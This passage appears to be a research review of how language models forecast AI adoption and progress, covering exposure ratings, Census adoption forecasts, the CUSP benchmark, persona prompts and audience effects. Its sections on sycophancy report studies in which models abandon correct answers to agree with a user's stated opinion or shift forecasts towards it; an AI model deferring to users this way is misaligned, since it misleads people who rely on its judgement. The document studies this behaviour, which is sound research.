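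The models agreed much more on how jobs ranked by exposure, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. Raising the required time saving from 25% to 50% had a similar effect to changing the model. The share of highly exposed jobs fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs changed little.

There is no official record of the correct share, so the results can't show which models overestimated it. But they show that a narrow range from one model could exclude another model's estimate for the same jobs. Averaging the nine models reduces the effect of their individual errors, but Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove or reveal a bias that all nine share.

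Newer models didn't generally give higher ratings. The average score fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Google's models, while OpenAI's rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. This is some evidence against the idea that each generation of models overestimates AI more than the last, at least for this kind of rating.

Exposure describes what AI could do for a task, not whether anyone uses it. Workers in exposed jobs may not use AI because their employer bans it, they don't know about it, or they prefer their existing methods. In the British survey, about 31% of workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs reported using AI software in late 2023, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and education. The figure rose to 47% in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth it was 9% and then 7%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Exposure therefore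 helps predict who uses AI, but even in the most exposed jobs, fewer than half of workers reported using it.

### Firms' own forecasts

Neither Osborn and colleagues nor Henseke and colleagues checked a model's forecast of an adoption rate against a later survey. The claim that models overestimate adoption therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly that they give inflated estimates of AI salaries and degrees and overshoot on growth curves.

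The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which provides human forecasts for comparison. Fortune (2024) reported the first expectation below, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the rate for May 2026. The rate for September 2024 follows from Allen's growth figures.

| When firms answered | Expected rate | Later rate |
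|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% by early autumn | About 5.7% in September 2024 |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% within six months | In line with expectations by the end of June |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 22% within six months | 19.8% in early May and 22% at the end of July |
| End of July 2026 | About 25% within six months | 24.6% by early October |

Firms overestimated adoption in 2024, were about right in 2025, and seem likely to have underestimated it in the second half of 2026. The last comparison is provisional because the six months have not ended. The think tank EIG notes that firms' expected use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use picked up.

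These figures are a useful benchmark, but they aren't quite forecasts of the national rate, because each firm answers only for itself and the published figure is the share that say yes. Suppose 100 firms don't use AI and each sees a 30% chance of using it within six months. If firms say yes only when they think use is more likely than not, all 100 will say no, but about 30 will go on to use AI.

A direct test would give a model the exact Census question and a date after its knowledge cutoff, and ask for a point forecast and a 90% interval. Researchers could compare the model's error with the errors of the firms' forecast and a no-change forecast. The no-change forecast is sometimes hard to beat. In early 2024 the rate was 5.4%, and a no-change forecast for September would have been off by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the firms. But the rate was 18% around the start of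 2026, and a no-change forecast for the end of July would have been about four points too low, while the firms' forecast of 22% was correct. Researchers would also need to run the test with and without the firms' published expectations in the prompt, since a model could do well by repeating them.

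## Forecasts of AI progress and of models' own work

When researchers ask language models for the date of an AI milestone, the models' answers are usually too late. Language models give inflated figures for AI salaries and degrees, which might suggest that they would overestimate the speed of AI progress too. The late dates are partly due to how researchers choose the questions, and the rest of the error has several possible causes.

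### Dates and probabilities for scientific advances

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the advances are in AI, and most of those come from popular papers and benchmark leaderboards. The others come mainly from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The test, called CUSP, has four kinds of question. These are the results for advances after each model's knowledge cutoff:

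| Task | Number of questions | Range of results across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 6,411 | 45.3–52.6% correct |
| Choose which of four methods will achieve it | 4,128 | 43.4–79.2% correct |
| Propose a method | 4,135 | 3.3–5.0 out of 10 |
| Give the month in which it will become public | 2,755 | Median of 4–26 months too late |

The yes-or-no questions come in two versions. One describes a real result, so the answer is yes. The other changes a detail, usually by raising a number, so that the answer is no. For example, a material blocked about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a certain thickness, and the altered question uses 75 instead.

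The correct answer to 57% of these questions is no, so a forecaster who always said no would have beaten every model. If the real and altered claims count equally, the models were right 47.6–51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Some of the "no" answers may also be wrong, because the researchers checked only that the original abstract didn't support the altered claim, and another team could have achieved the claimed result.

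The models also stated their confidence. On the yes-or-no questions, the expected calibration error was 0.16–0.31. GPT-5.4's confidence averaged 70%, but it was right only half the time. It was much better calibrated when choosing between methods, with an error of about 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well on that task, while the other four models had errors of roughly 0.3–0.4.

The models answered the date questions with a single month and no range, so the lateness is a directional bias. The median error was 4 months for Llama 3.3, 6.5 for GPT-5.4, 10–13 for three other models and 26 for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues also report a calibration error for dates, but they calculate it by comparing the model's confidence with a score that falls as the error grows. A date seven months off scores about 0.5, which doesn't mean the model was right half the time.

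The date a model gives for an event may not be the midpoint of its forecast. DeepSeek R1 gave a 70% chance that a model below a certain size would reach three benchmark scores by August 2025, and one did. When the researchers asked for the date, it gave July 2026. A 70% chance by August 2025 implies a midpoint before then.

### Why a sound forecaster would also look late

Every date question in CUSP concerns an advance that had happened by March 2026. These questions leave out advances that people expected by then but that didn't arrive, which makes any forecaster's predicted dates look too late.

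Suppose there are 100 AI milestones, each equally likely to be reached at any time in the next four years. A forecaster who knows this predicts the end of the second year for each one. After one year, a researcher makes a test from the milestones reached so far, which should number about 25. The forecaster's dates for these are all too late, by 18 months on average. If the researcher waited four years and included all 100 milestones, about half of the dates would be too late and half too early.

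The effect is strong for recent models. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, so the advances after it fall within seven months. A forecast for one of them can be years late but at most about six months early, unless the model names a date before its own cutoff. Telling the models that each advance happened before April 2026 would remove much of this problem.

Wu and colleagues compare the models with a simple rule that always gives the average date of the advances in the test. The rule beats every model, scoring 0.86 on GPT-5.4's questions, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5.4. But using the rule requires knowing when the advances happened, which no forecaster could know beforehand. Llama 3.3 may have had a similar advantage by coincidence, because many of its answers were around the middle of 2025, within the test period.

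The selection effect doesn't explain why the models differ so much. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have cutoffs only two months apart and answered nearly the same questions, but their median errors differ by 22 months, so at least one of them must have forecast badly.

### Results that avoid the selection effect

The yes-or-no questions include claims that didn't come true, so they can show whether the models share a tendency to expect too little. The percentages below follow from the published accuracy figures:

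| Model | Said yes to real advances | Said yes to altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 22% |

Two models leaned towards yes, three towards no, and one was balanced, so the models were not uniformly pessimistic. The models also barely distinguished between real and altered claims.

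Even a strong tendency to answer no could be reasonable, because most very specific findings that someone might describe in advance won't appear by a given month. One of GPT-5.4's explanations included this point. In CUSP, however, 43% of the claims are real because the researchers wrote them from published results, so a forecaster who expected the usual low rate would look both pessimistic and overconfident. This reasoning doesn't justify Llama 3.3's answers, which were nearly all yes, with an average confidence of 76%.

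Forecasts of a score on a fixed date also avoid the selection effect, because there will be a result whether progress is fast or slow. In April 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, was 56.8% without tools such as web search. The six models forecast a best score of 59–68% in October 2026 and 62–74% a year later.

All six forecasts imply a slowdown. According to another CUSP question, the score reached 21.6% in June 2025, so it rose by about 3.5 percentage points a month over the next ten months. The forecasts for October 2026 imply a rise of only 0.4–1.9 points a month. Forecasting a slowdown might be sensible, since progress often slows as a score approaches its maximum. Wu and colleagues published the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they couldn't assess whether the models were too cautious.

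Some of the forecasts are also impossible. DeepSeek R1 expected a best score of 64% in April 2027 and 62% in October 2027, but the best score achieved so far can't fall.

### AI milestones compared with other fields

The models predicted the dates of AI advances much more accurately than those of advances in other fields. On the date score, where 1 means the exact month, they averaged 0.46 for AI and 0.19–0.29 for biology, medicine, physics and the other named sciences. A single forecast that is off by about eight months would score 0.46, and one that is off by about 15 months would score 0.22, which is the average for physics.

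This doesn't necessarily mean they understand AI better. If the models just expected AI advances sooner, their dates would score higher, because every advance in the test happened by March 2026. The result is still evidence against the idea that models are especially pessimistic about AI. On the yes-or-no questions, their accuracy for AI was 49.8%, about the same as for other subjects.

Wu and colleagues also gave people questions about 100 AI advances, along with the same background material that GPT-4o had found in a restricted web search:

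| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advance will happen | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which method will achieve it | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The human participants made their forecasts after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any result they recognised, but they could still have known roughly how fast AI had progressed, whereas GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023. GPT-4o is also one of the weaker models in CUSP, so the gap may be smaller for newer models.

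One AI question was still unresolved when the models forecast it. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all the models had forecast. The example rules out leakage, but it is a single case and the selection effect still applies. The first milestones to be reached are often those where progress was unexpectedly fast, and a forecast made in April for something that happened in May could hardly have been too early.

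### Predicting the results of machine learning experiments

AI companies increasingly use models to suggest and run experiments that might improve other models. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how much the changes tried in such experiments will help.

Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The researchers asked for half the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, so that the results would vary. Each model also wrote the code for its own changes. Five models then predicted the new score from the original program, its score and the proposed change. The analysis covers the 269 changes with usable results.

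To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes for that task. They fitted a line showing how the predicted change varied with the actual one. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted change rose by as much as the actual change. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Model | Correct direction | R² | Slope, predicted on actual | Slope, actual on predicted |
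|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The paper concludes from the first set of slopes that all the models underestimate the size of large changes. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1. Suppose half of the changes raise a score by two points, half have no effect, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. The best prediction for every change is one point, which is right on average but only half the actual gain for the changes that worked. As with the dates in CUSP, sorting the cases by their outcomes makes a calibrated forecast look biased.

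Calibration depends on the reverse slope, which measures how much actual improvement increased with predicted improvement. The paper doesn't report this slope, but it equals R² divided by the published slope and is shown in the last column of the table. For Claude Opus 5.5, each extra point of predicted improvement came with only 0.80 points of actual improvement. All five values are below 1, so the models' predictions were too extreme, by about 25% for the best model and 60% for the worst. This fits the results from the simulated call centre, where models overstated the effects of several changes.

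Random differences between training runs can't explain this. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, and the resulting noise lowers R² and the slope of predicted on actual changes, but it doesn't systematically lower the slope of actual on predicted changes.

The fitted lines passed close to zero, so the models weren't too optimistic about changes in general. They also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. Their predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is some evidence against the view that models overrate AI work because they identify with it.

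The models were less reliable when they proposed changes. Of the changes meant to improve a score, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's did so, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 for one task and 0.02 for another, so a good record on one kind of experiment is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

More reasoning improved the three strongest models' predictions but hardly helped the two weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. The models gave only single-number predictions, so the study doesn't test whether their ranges would have been too narrow.

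### How long a model's own tasks take

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, including writing code, summarising text and answering questions. The tasks took between one and 90 seconds. The two commercial models overestimated the time: GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two small open-weight models underestimated it, with median estimates of 0.55 times the actual time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. The paper's claim that models overestimated the time four- to sevenfold therefore describes only the commercial models.

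Garikaparthi suggests that models are trained on text about how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed, which depends partly on the hardware. This could explain why GPT-5 predicted that work would take minutes when it took seconds. It explains the underestimates less well. OLMo3-7B overestimated the time for easy tasks and underestimated it for hard ones, which would happen if its estimates depended little on the task.

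In another test, the models had to say which of two tasks would take longer. They did almost perfectly on random pairs. Garikaparthi then selected 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled as harder took less time. GPT-5 was right on only two of those 11. Because these pairs are exceptions to the rule that harder tasks usually take longer, one would expect a model that relies on the rule to score low on them. The result doesn't mean that GPT-5 would do worse than guessing in ordinary use.

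The models' time estimates for longer work were also poor. They were wrong by a factor of 5–10 on six tasks that involved several steps and tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-4o gave an estimate of "30 seconds" after finishing tasks that had taken ten minutes. The models therefore don't consistently overestimate how long their work takes.

These errors concern the running time of a particular system, which a model could not learn from reading about AI. They are weak evidence about how fast a model expects the field to progress.

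### Human forecasts of AI progress

People have often underestimated AI progress too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests organised by Jacob Steinhardt, in which one benchmark result, 50.3%, was far into the tail of the forecasters' distributions. In a later contest, for 2023, forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts expected even less.

More recent forecasts were closer. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments for the end of 2025. Most said they had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030. Some also gave 80% intervals:

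| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
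| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. The largest underestimate in dollars was for revenue, and forecasters overestimated public concern. Those who expected very fast progress in the long run were about as accurate on the benchmarks as the others.

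Across the seven questions, the intervals contained the outcome about 77% of the time, close to the target of 80%. This looks much better than the models' results on other topics, but it depends on only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown more slowly, for example, the same intervals could have had much higher coverage. Giving an interval was also optional, and the people who gave one may have been more careful than the rest.

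The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey conducted in April and May 2026 of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. This suggests they came to see their earlier forecasts as too low, but it doesn't show whether the new ones are accurate.

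Language models may have picked up some of this caution from the many past human forecasts in their training text, but none of these studies tests that.

### Whether outdated knowledge explains the late dates

If a model treats an old benchmark score from its training text as current, it will forecast a later date for a milestone than someone with up-to-date figures would.

An outdated starting figure accounted for 40% of the error in the median revenue forecast. The survey gave starting revenue as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth.

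Knowledge of only an old score can't explain why the models' dates for OSWorld-Verified were too late, because the question included the current score. The same is true of the forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam. The models could still have had an outdated idea of how fast scores rise. Even a forecaster with good data can make that mistake. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a trend from many models' benchmark results, and forecasts from that trend would also have underestimated the latest year's progress. The underestimate was larger when the analysis included earlier, slower years.

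In one CUSP experiment, models could search the web for material from before their knowledge cutoffs, which could fill gaps in what they had learned. For advances after the cutoff, this raised the date score from 0.24 to 0.31 for GPT-5.4, from 0.35 to 0.43 for DeepSeek R1 and from 0.27 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Missing knowledge from before the cutoff therefore seems to explain only a small part of the errors. The experiment can't show how much newer information would have helped, and earlier information would not remove the selection effect.

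The models may also have misunderstood when the question was being asked. The example date question in the paper asks when a method "will be developed" and doesn't give the current date. A model could reasonably assume that the advance was still in the future and choose a date after its training ended. In line with this, all four models with data for both periods had lower date scores for advances before their cutoffs than for those after them, although they might have read about the earlier ones. When GPT-5.4 could search only material from before its cutoff, its score on the earlier advances rose from 0.28 to 0.72, probably because it could find that they had already happened.

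On present evidence, old training text is at most one of several reasons for the late dates. It should matter most in fields that change quickly, so it should make the dates for AI especially late, but in CUSP, AI had the best date scores of any field. The selection effect makes that comparison uncertain.

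## Experiments that change the persona, the audience or the supplied reading

The manager who wants to know what share of firms will use AI next year could add several kinds of information to the question:

- a persona prompt, such as "You are the founder of an AI start-up"
- a stated audience, such as "A sceptical board member will read your answer"
- reading material, such as a report on how quickly firms adopted earlier technologies

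A persona prompt assigns the model a role to answer in. A stated audience leaves the model answering as an assistant but might push the forecast towards what that reader would like to hear. Supplied reading can contain evidence, so a forecast that changes afterwards may simply be better informed. Everyday prompts often mix these. For example, "I run an AI fund and I expect 45%" identifies the reader, gives the reader's opinion and supplies a number the model could treat as evidence.

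### How a persona can change the question

Suppose a model forecasts that 30% of firms will use AI, but gives 36% when it answers as the founder of an AI start-up. The persona may have changed the model's estimate of adoption, but it may also have changed the question from "what will happen?" to "what would this person say?" Founders of AI start-ups probably expect faster adoption than most people, so 36% could be a good prediction of a founder's answer even if it is too high as a forecast of adoption.

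There is some evidence that models answer as their assigned persona might. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks involving factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The largest Llama and Gemma models tended to score higher when the persona had more education, and did so in 51–88% of the tasks. Telling a model that it is "uneducated" removes nothing from its training, so a lower score suggests that the model answered as such a person might. The effect was small, with each step up in education raising accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across all nine models.

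Irrelevant details about the persona also affected the answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and compared the worst result in each group with the result for no persona. Accuracy fell significantly in 14–59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of six or twelve results makes a drop more likely to appear by chance, but a separate analysis of all the names and colours together also found a significant drop.

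None of these tasks involves forecasting, so the results can't show how much a name or a colour would change a forecast of AI adoption. But they suggest that an experiment on personas needs a control with an irrelevant persona, because any extra sentence might change the answer.

### Economic forecasts with expert personas

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested whether expert personas improve forecasts of the euro area economy. They used the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which covers inflation, economic growth and unemployment. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025, as each of 2,368 economics experts. The researchers also collected 100 answers per round using the same prompt without a persona.

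GPT-4o's median forecasts were about as accurate as the human panel's, and the personas made almost no difference. Removing them changed the median error by an average of 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). The published difference and its test statistic have opposite signs, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o did slightly better with or without them.

The personas had little opportunity to affect the forecasts, because each prompt contained the latest economic data, the ECB's most recent statement and the median forecasts from the previous survey. A model could do well by staying close to those medians, whatever its persona. Iadisernia and Camassa also kept only personas with a neutral description, excluding, for example, an economist who was optimistic about US growth and a technologist who was sceptical about the benefits of information technology. Opinionated personas like these are the most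 likely to change a forecast about AI.

Memorization could also have hidden an effect of the personas. GPT-4o's training text may cover the outcomes of the first 44 rounds, and a model that has memorized an outcome is less likely to vary its answer with the persona. Only the six rounds from 2024 onwards avoid this problem. In a similar test on a US survey, Hansen and colleagues found that removing personas did make the forecasts less accurate. They had written their personas by hand from the backgrounds of the survey's real participants.

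The simulated experts also agreed with one another far more than the human forecasters did. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the forecasts for the following year, in percentage points:

| Quantity | GPT-4o with personas | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.045 | 0.242 |
| Economic growth | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment | 0.046 | 0.296 |

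For most of the quantities and time horizons, at least half of the personas typically gave exactly the same number.

The spread among simulated experts' forecasts is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. In the rounds from 2013 to 2023, GPT-4o's forecasts of the following year's inflation missed by an average of 0.95 percentage points, about 23 times the standard deviation among the personas. The human forecasters' spread was also too small to measure uncertainty well, but their average error was only about four times their standard deviation.

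### Equal accuracy with different numbers

Personas may change the forecasts despite the finding that they don't change accuracy. If 22% of firms turn out to use AI, for example, forecasts of 18% and 26% are equally accurate. A persona that raised every forecast could also improve some and worsen others, leaving the average error unchanged. To find out whether a persona changes the forecasts, researchers need to compare them question by question and record the direction of each change.

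*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain request for yes-or-no forecasts with 37 other prompts. Four models gave probabilities for 100 events, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. All the outcomes became known after the models' knowledge cutoffs. One prompt told the model that it was a highly accurate "superforecaster", a term for people with exceptional forecasting records.

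The superforecaster persona made the model's forecasts more confident but no more accurate. Their average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 percentage points with the plain request to 17.1 with the persona, while the average forecast stayed at 45.3%. The average Brier score changed by only 0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.011.

The extra confidence may not come from the persona. Asking the model to reason step by step, without a persona, moved its forecasts almost exactly as far from 50% as the persona did (17.2 points). Any prompt that leads a model to write more before answering might have a similar effect.

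### Prompts that helped or did harm

Most of the other prompts also made little difference to accuracy. The most helpful one asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, and it improved the Brier score by 0.014. That result would be significant on its own (p of about 0.01), but it is not significant after a correction for testing 37 prompts. A simpler analysis found significant improvements from this prompt and two others, including one that asked the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events. This is weaker evidence because the analysis does not account for the same questions and models appearing repeatedly.

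The clearest effects were harmful:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 |
| Start with a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Give odds, then revise them under several conditions | +0.023 |

The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.22, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first two prompts therefore removed most of the models' advantage over someone with no information. The third prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, comes from a second experiment that included two reasoning models.

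The Bayesian prompt also produced the most confident forecasts, at an average of 19.9 points from 50%. It made the forecasts less accurate, even though its instructions sound careful. A direct warning about overconfidence had almost no effect. With it, the forecasts averaged 13.7 points from 50%, and the estimated change in the Brier score was zero to three decimal places.

These results concern probabilities of events, so they don't show whether any of the prompts would widen a model's forecast range for a quantity such as AI adoption. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

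### The reader's identity and the reader's opinion

No published experiment seems to have changed only the stated audience for a model's forecast about AI, for example from an investor to a sceptic or an official. The closest evidence comes from tests with factual questions and from forecasts on other subjects.

Two of the prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested gave the model information about the user. One said that the forecast was very important to the user's career, and the other that getting it right mattered to the user personally and professionally. With both prompts, the change in accuracy was well within the margin of error, and the forecasts stayed about as close to 50% as before. But neither prompt hinted at what the user hoped to hear.

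Researchers have done much more work on sycophancy, models' tendency to go along with a user's views. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

An agreement rate alone can exaggerate sycophancy, since a model might have given the same wrong answer if the user had stated no opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore asks each question with and without the user's opinion, and counts an answer as sycophantic only if stating the opinion changes it. A test of forecasts about AI would need the same comparison. If the manager expects 40% and the model replies with 40%, we can't tell whether the manager's view influenced the forecast without also asking the model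 the same question with that view left out.

A user is both the source of an opinion and the audience for the answer, and most tests of sycophancy change both at once. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated the two. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

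The user's claim pulled the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions. The models hadn't ignored the information about the audience. Shapira and colleagues checked this by asking them who would receive the output, and by adding a choice in which one option earned points only if the user saw the response.

The result counts against the idea that models agree with users only to please them. It tells us less about how a stated audience would affect a forecast. Both versions of the prompt said that only correctness counted, which may have removed the main reason to please the reader. The experiment also compared having a reader with having none, rather than comparing readers who would presumably want different answers, such as an investor and a sceptic. The models also chose between fixed options, which can conceal small shifts. For example, a forecast of AI adoption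 could move from 30% to 33% without changing which option the model chose.

### How much a stated opinion moves a number

Measuring probabilities reveals smaller shifts. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the same prompt. In one version nobody gave an opinion, in another a named person expected the outcome, and in the third the user expected it. The questions covered how a conversation would end (a kind of forecast), whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

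The version that attributes the opinion to a named person is a useful control, because an opinion can be evidence. Someone who expects a negotiation to succeed may have a good reason, and a sensible forecaster would give that some weight. If the forecast moves further when the opinion is the user's, the extra movement is more likely to be deference.

Atwell and colleagues report the changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. Assuming natural logarithms, the next table shows what their results would mean for a model that gave a 50% probability without any opinion:

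| Model | Named person expects the outcome | User expects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 49% | 76% |

All six models moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the named person's. Most of GPT-4o-mini's movement came from attributing the opinion to anyone at all, while almost all of the two Llama models' movement came from attributing it to the user. Most of these models are small, so the largest shifts may not be typical of the leading models of 2026.

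In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the newer models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an acquaintance of the user. They followed experts and reference works much more often than either, and when the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, they usually gave the source's answer. If this carries over to forecasts, a vendor's report that predicts 45% adoption could move a model's number more than the manager's opinion.

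A model can resist the user's opinion without being better at judging evidence. In a comparison that included both correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Claude Opus 5 therefore resisted correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. A test of AI forecasts should check both whether the model ignores unsupported opinions and whether it changes its number when given relevant data.

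### Opposite histories

The newsletter post *The Next Big Thing is Me* describes an informal experiment from 2026 that varied what six models read before they were asked what humanity's next great leap would be. Each model read a long selection of history. One version covered successes such as vaccines and electrification, another covered disasters such as Chernobyl and leaded gasoline, and a third mixed the two equally. None of the versions mentioned AI.

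Several models named AI anyway. GPT predicted in nearly half of its answers that AI agents would become general-purpose infrastructure, and it supported the prediction with whatever it had just read. After reading about successes, it compared AI to transistors and the internet, and after reading about disasters, it compared AI to asbestos and leaded gasoline, which had also spread before people understood their harm. Claude also often named AI, but it became more pessimistic and less confident as the share of disasters in its reading grew.

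Other models changed their predictions. AI appeared in barely a fifth of Gemini's answers. Gemini predicted crops that make their own fertiliser after reading about successes, and degradable materials after reading about disasters. Mistral's model gave quite different predictions after reading nearly identical material.

GPT's answers suggest that the reasons a model gives for a forecast may not be what produced the forecast. A reader who saw only one answer would probably think the prediction followed from the history. But keeping the same prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. The history of asbestos is of little use in predicting which technology will come next, and a human expert might also name AI after reading either version.

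The experiment has several weaknesses. The post doesn't report how many times each model answered or which model versions the author used. The experiment also had no condition without any history, so it can't show how often the models would have named AI by default. Asking for the "next great leap" may favour AI, as superlatives might in the recommendation requests discussed earlier. The author's explanations for the differences, such as the companies' cultures, are guesses. Because the answers are text, they can't show whether the reading would have shifted a numerical forecast or widened its range.

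### A test that crosses persona and audience

A stronger experiment would combine every persona with every audience and repeat each combination many times. Repetition matters because a model can give different numbers for the same prompt. If its forecasts of AI adoption have a standard deviation of four percentage points, two runs of an identical prompt will differ by more than three points about 60% of the time. Someone who tried each prompt once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the persona.

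How researchers sample answers can also affect the size of a measured shift. In tests by Atwell and colleagues, the user's opinion would have moved Mistral's model from 50% to 66% when the model gave a single answer with randomness turned off. With five answers per question and some randomness, the figure would have been 54% instead of 66%.

Suppose researchers ask a model what share of US firms will report using AI in a given future month, in the exact words of the Census survey. They run each combination 64 times, in a new conversation each time. These are invented averages of the point forecasts:

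| Persona | No reader stated | Investor in AI | Sceptical official |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 32.9% | 29.6% |
| "Your favourite colour is green" | 30.5% | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| Founder of an AI start-up | 36.2% | 39.0% | 35.7% |

With a standard deviation of four points, each average has a standard error of 0.5 points. A comparison between two whole rows or two whole columns uses 192 runs on each side, so its margin of error is about 0.8 points.

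The founder persona raises the forecast by 6.1 points on average, and the investor audience raises it by 2.9 points compared with no stated reader. Both shifts are much too large to be sampling noise. The favourite colour raises the forecast by 0.6 points and the sceptical official lowers it by 0.4, but both changes could easily be chance. The investor audience has about the same effect with the founder persona (2.8 points) as without it (2.9), so the persona and the audience seem to work independently. If the forecast with both had been 45% instead of 39%, the combination would have had an effect of its own.

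More runs reduce sampling noise, but they can't show whether a result depends on the exact wording. "Founder of an AI start-up" and "head of a young AI company" might give different averages, and 64 runs with only one of those phrases wouldn't reveal the difference. Researchers would need several wordings for each persona and audience, and should treat both the wordings and the runs as samples.

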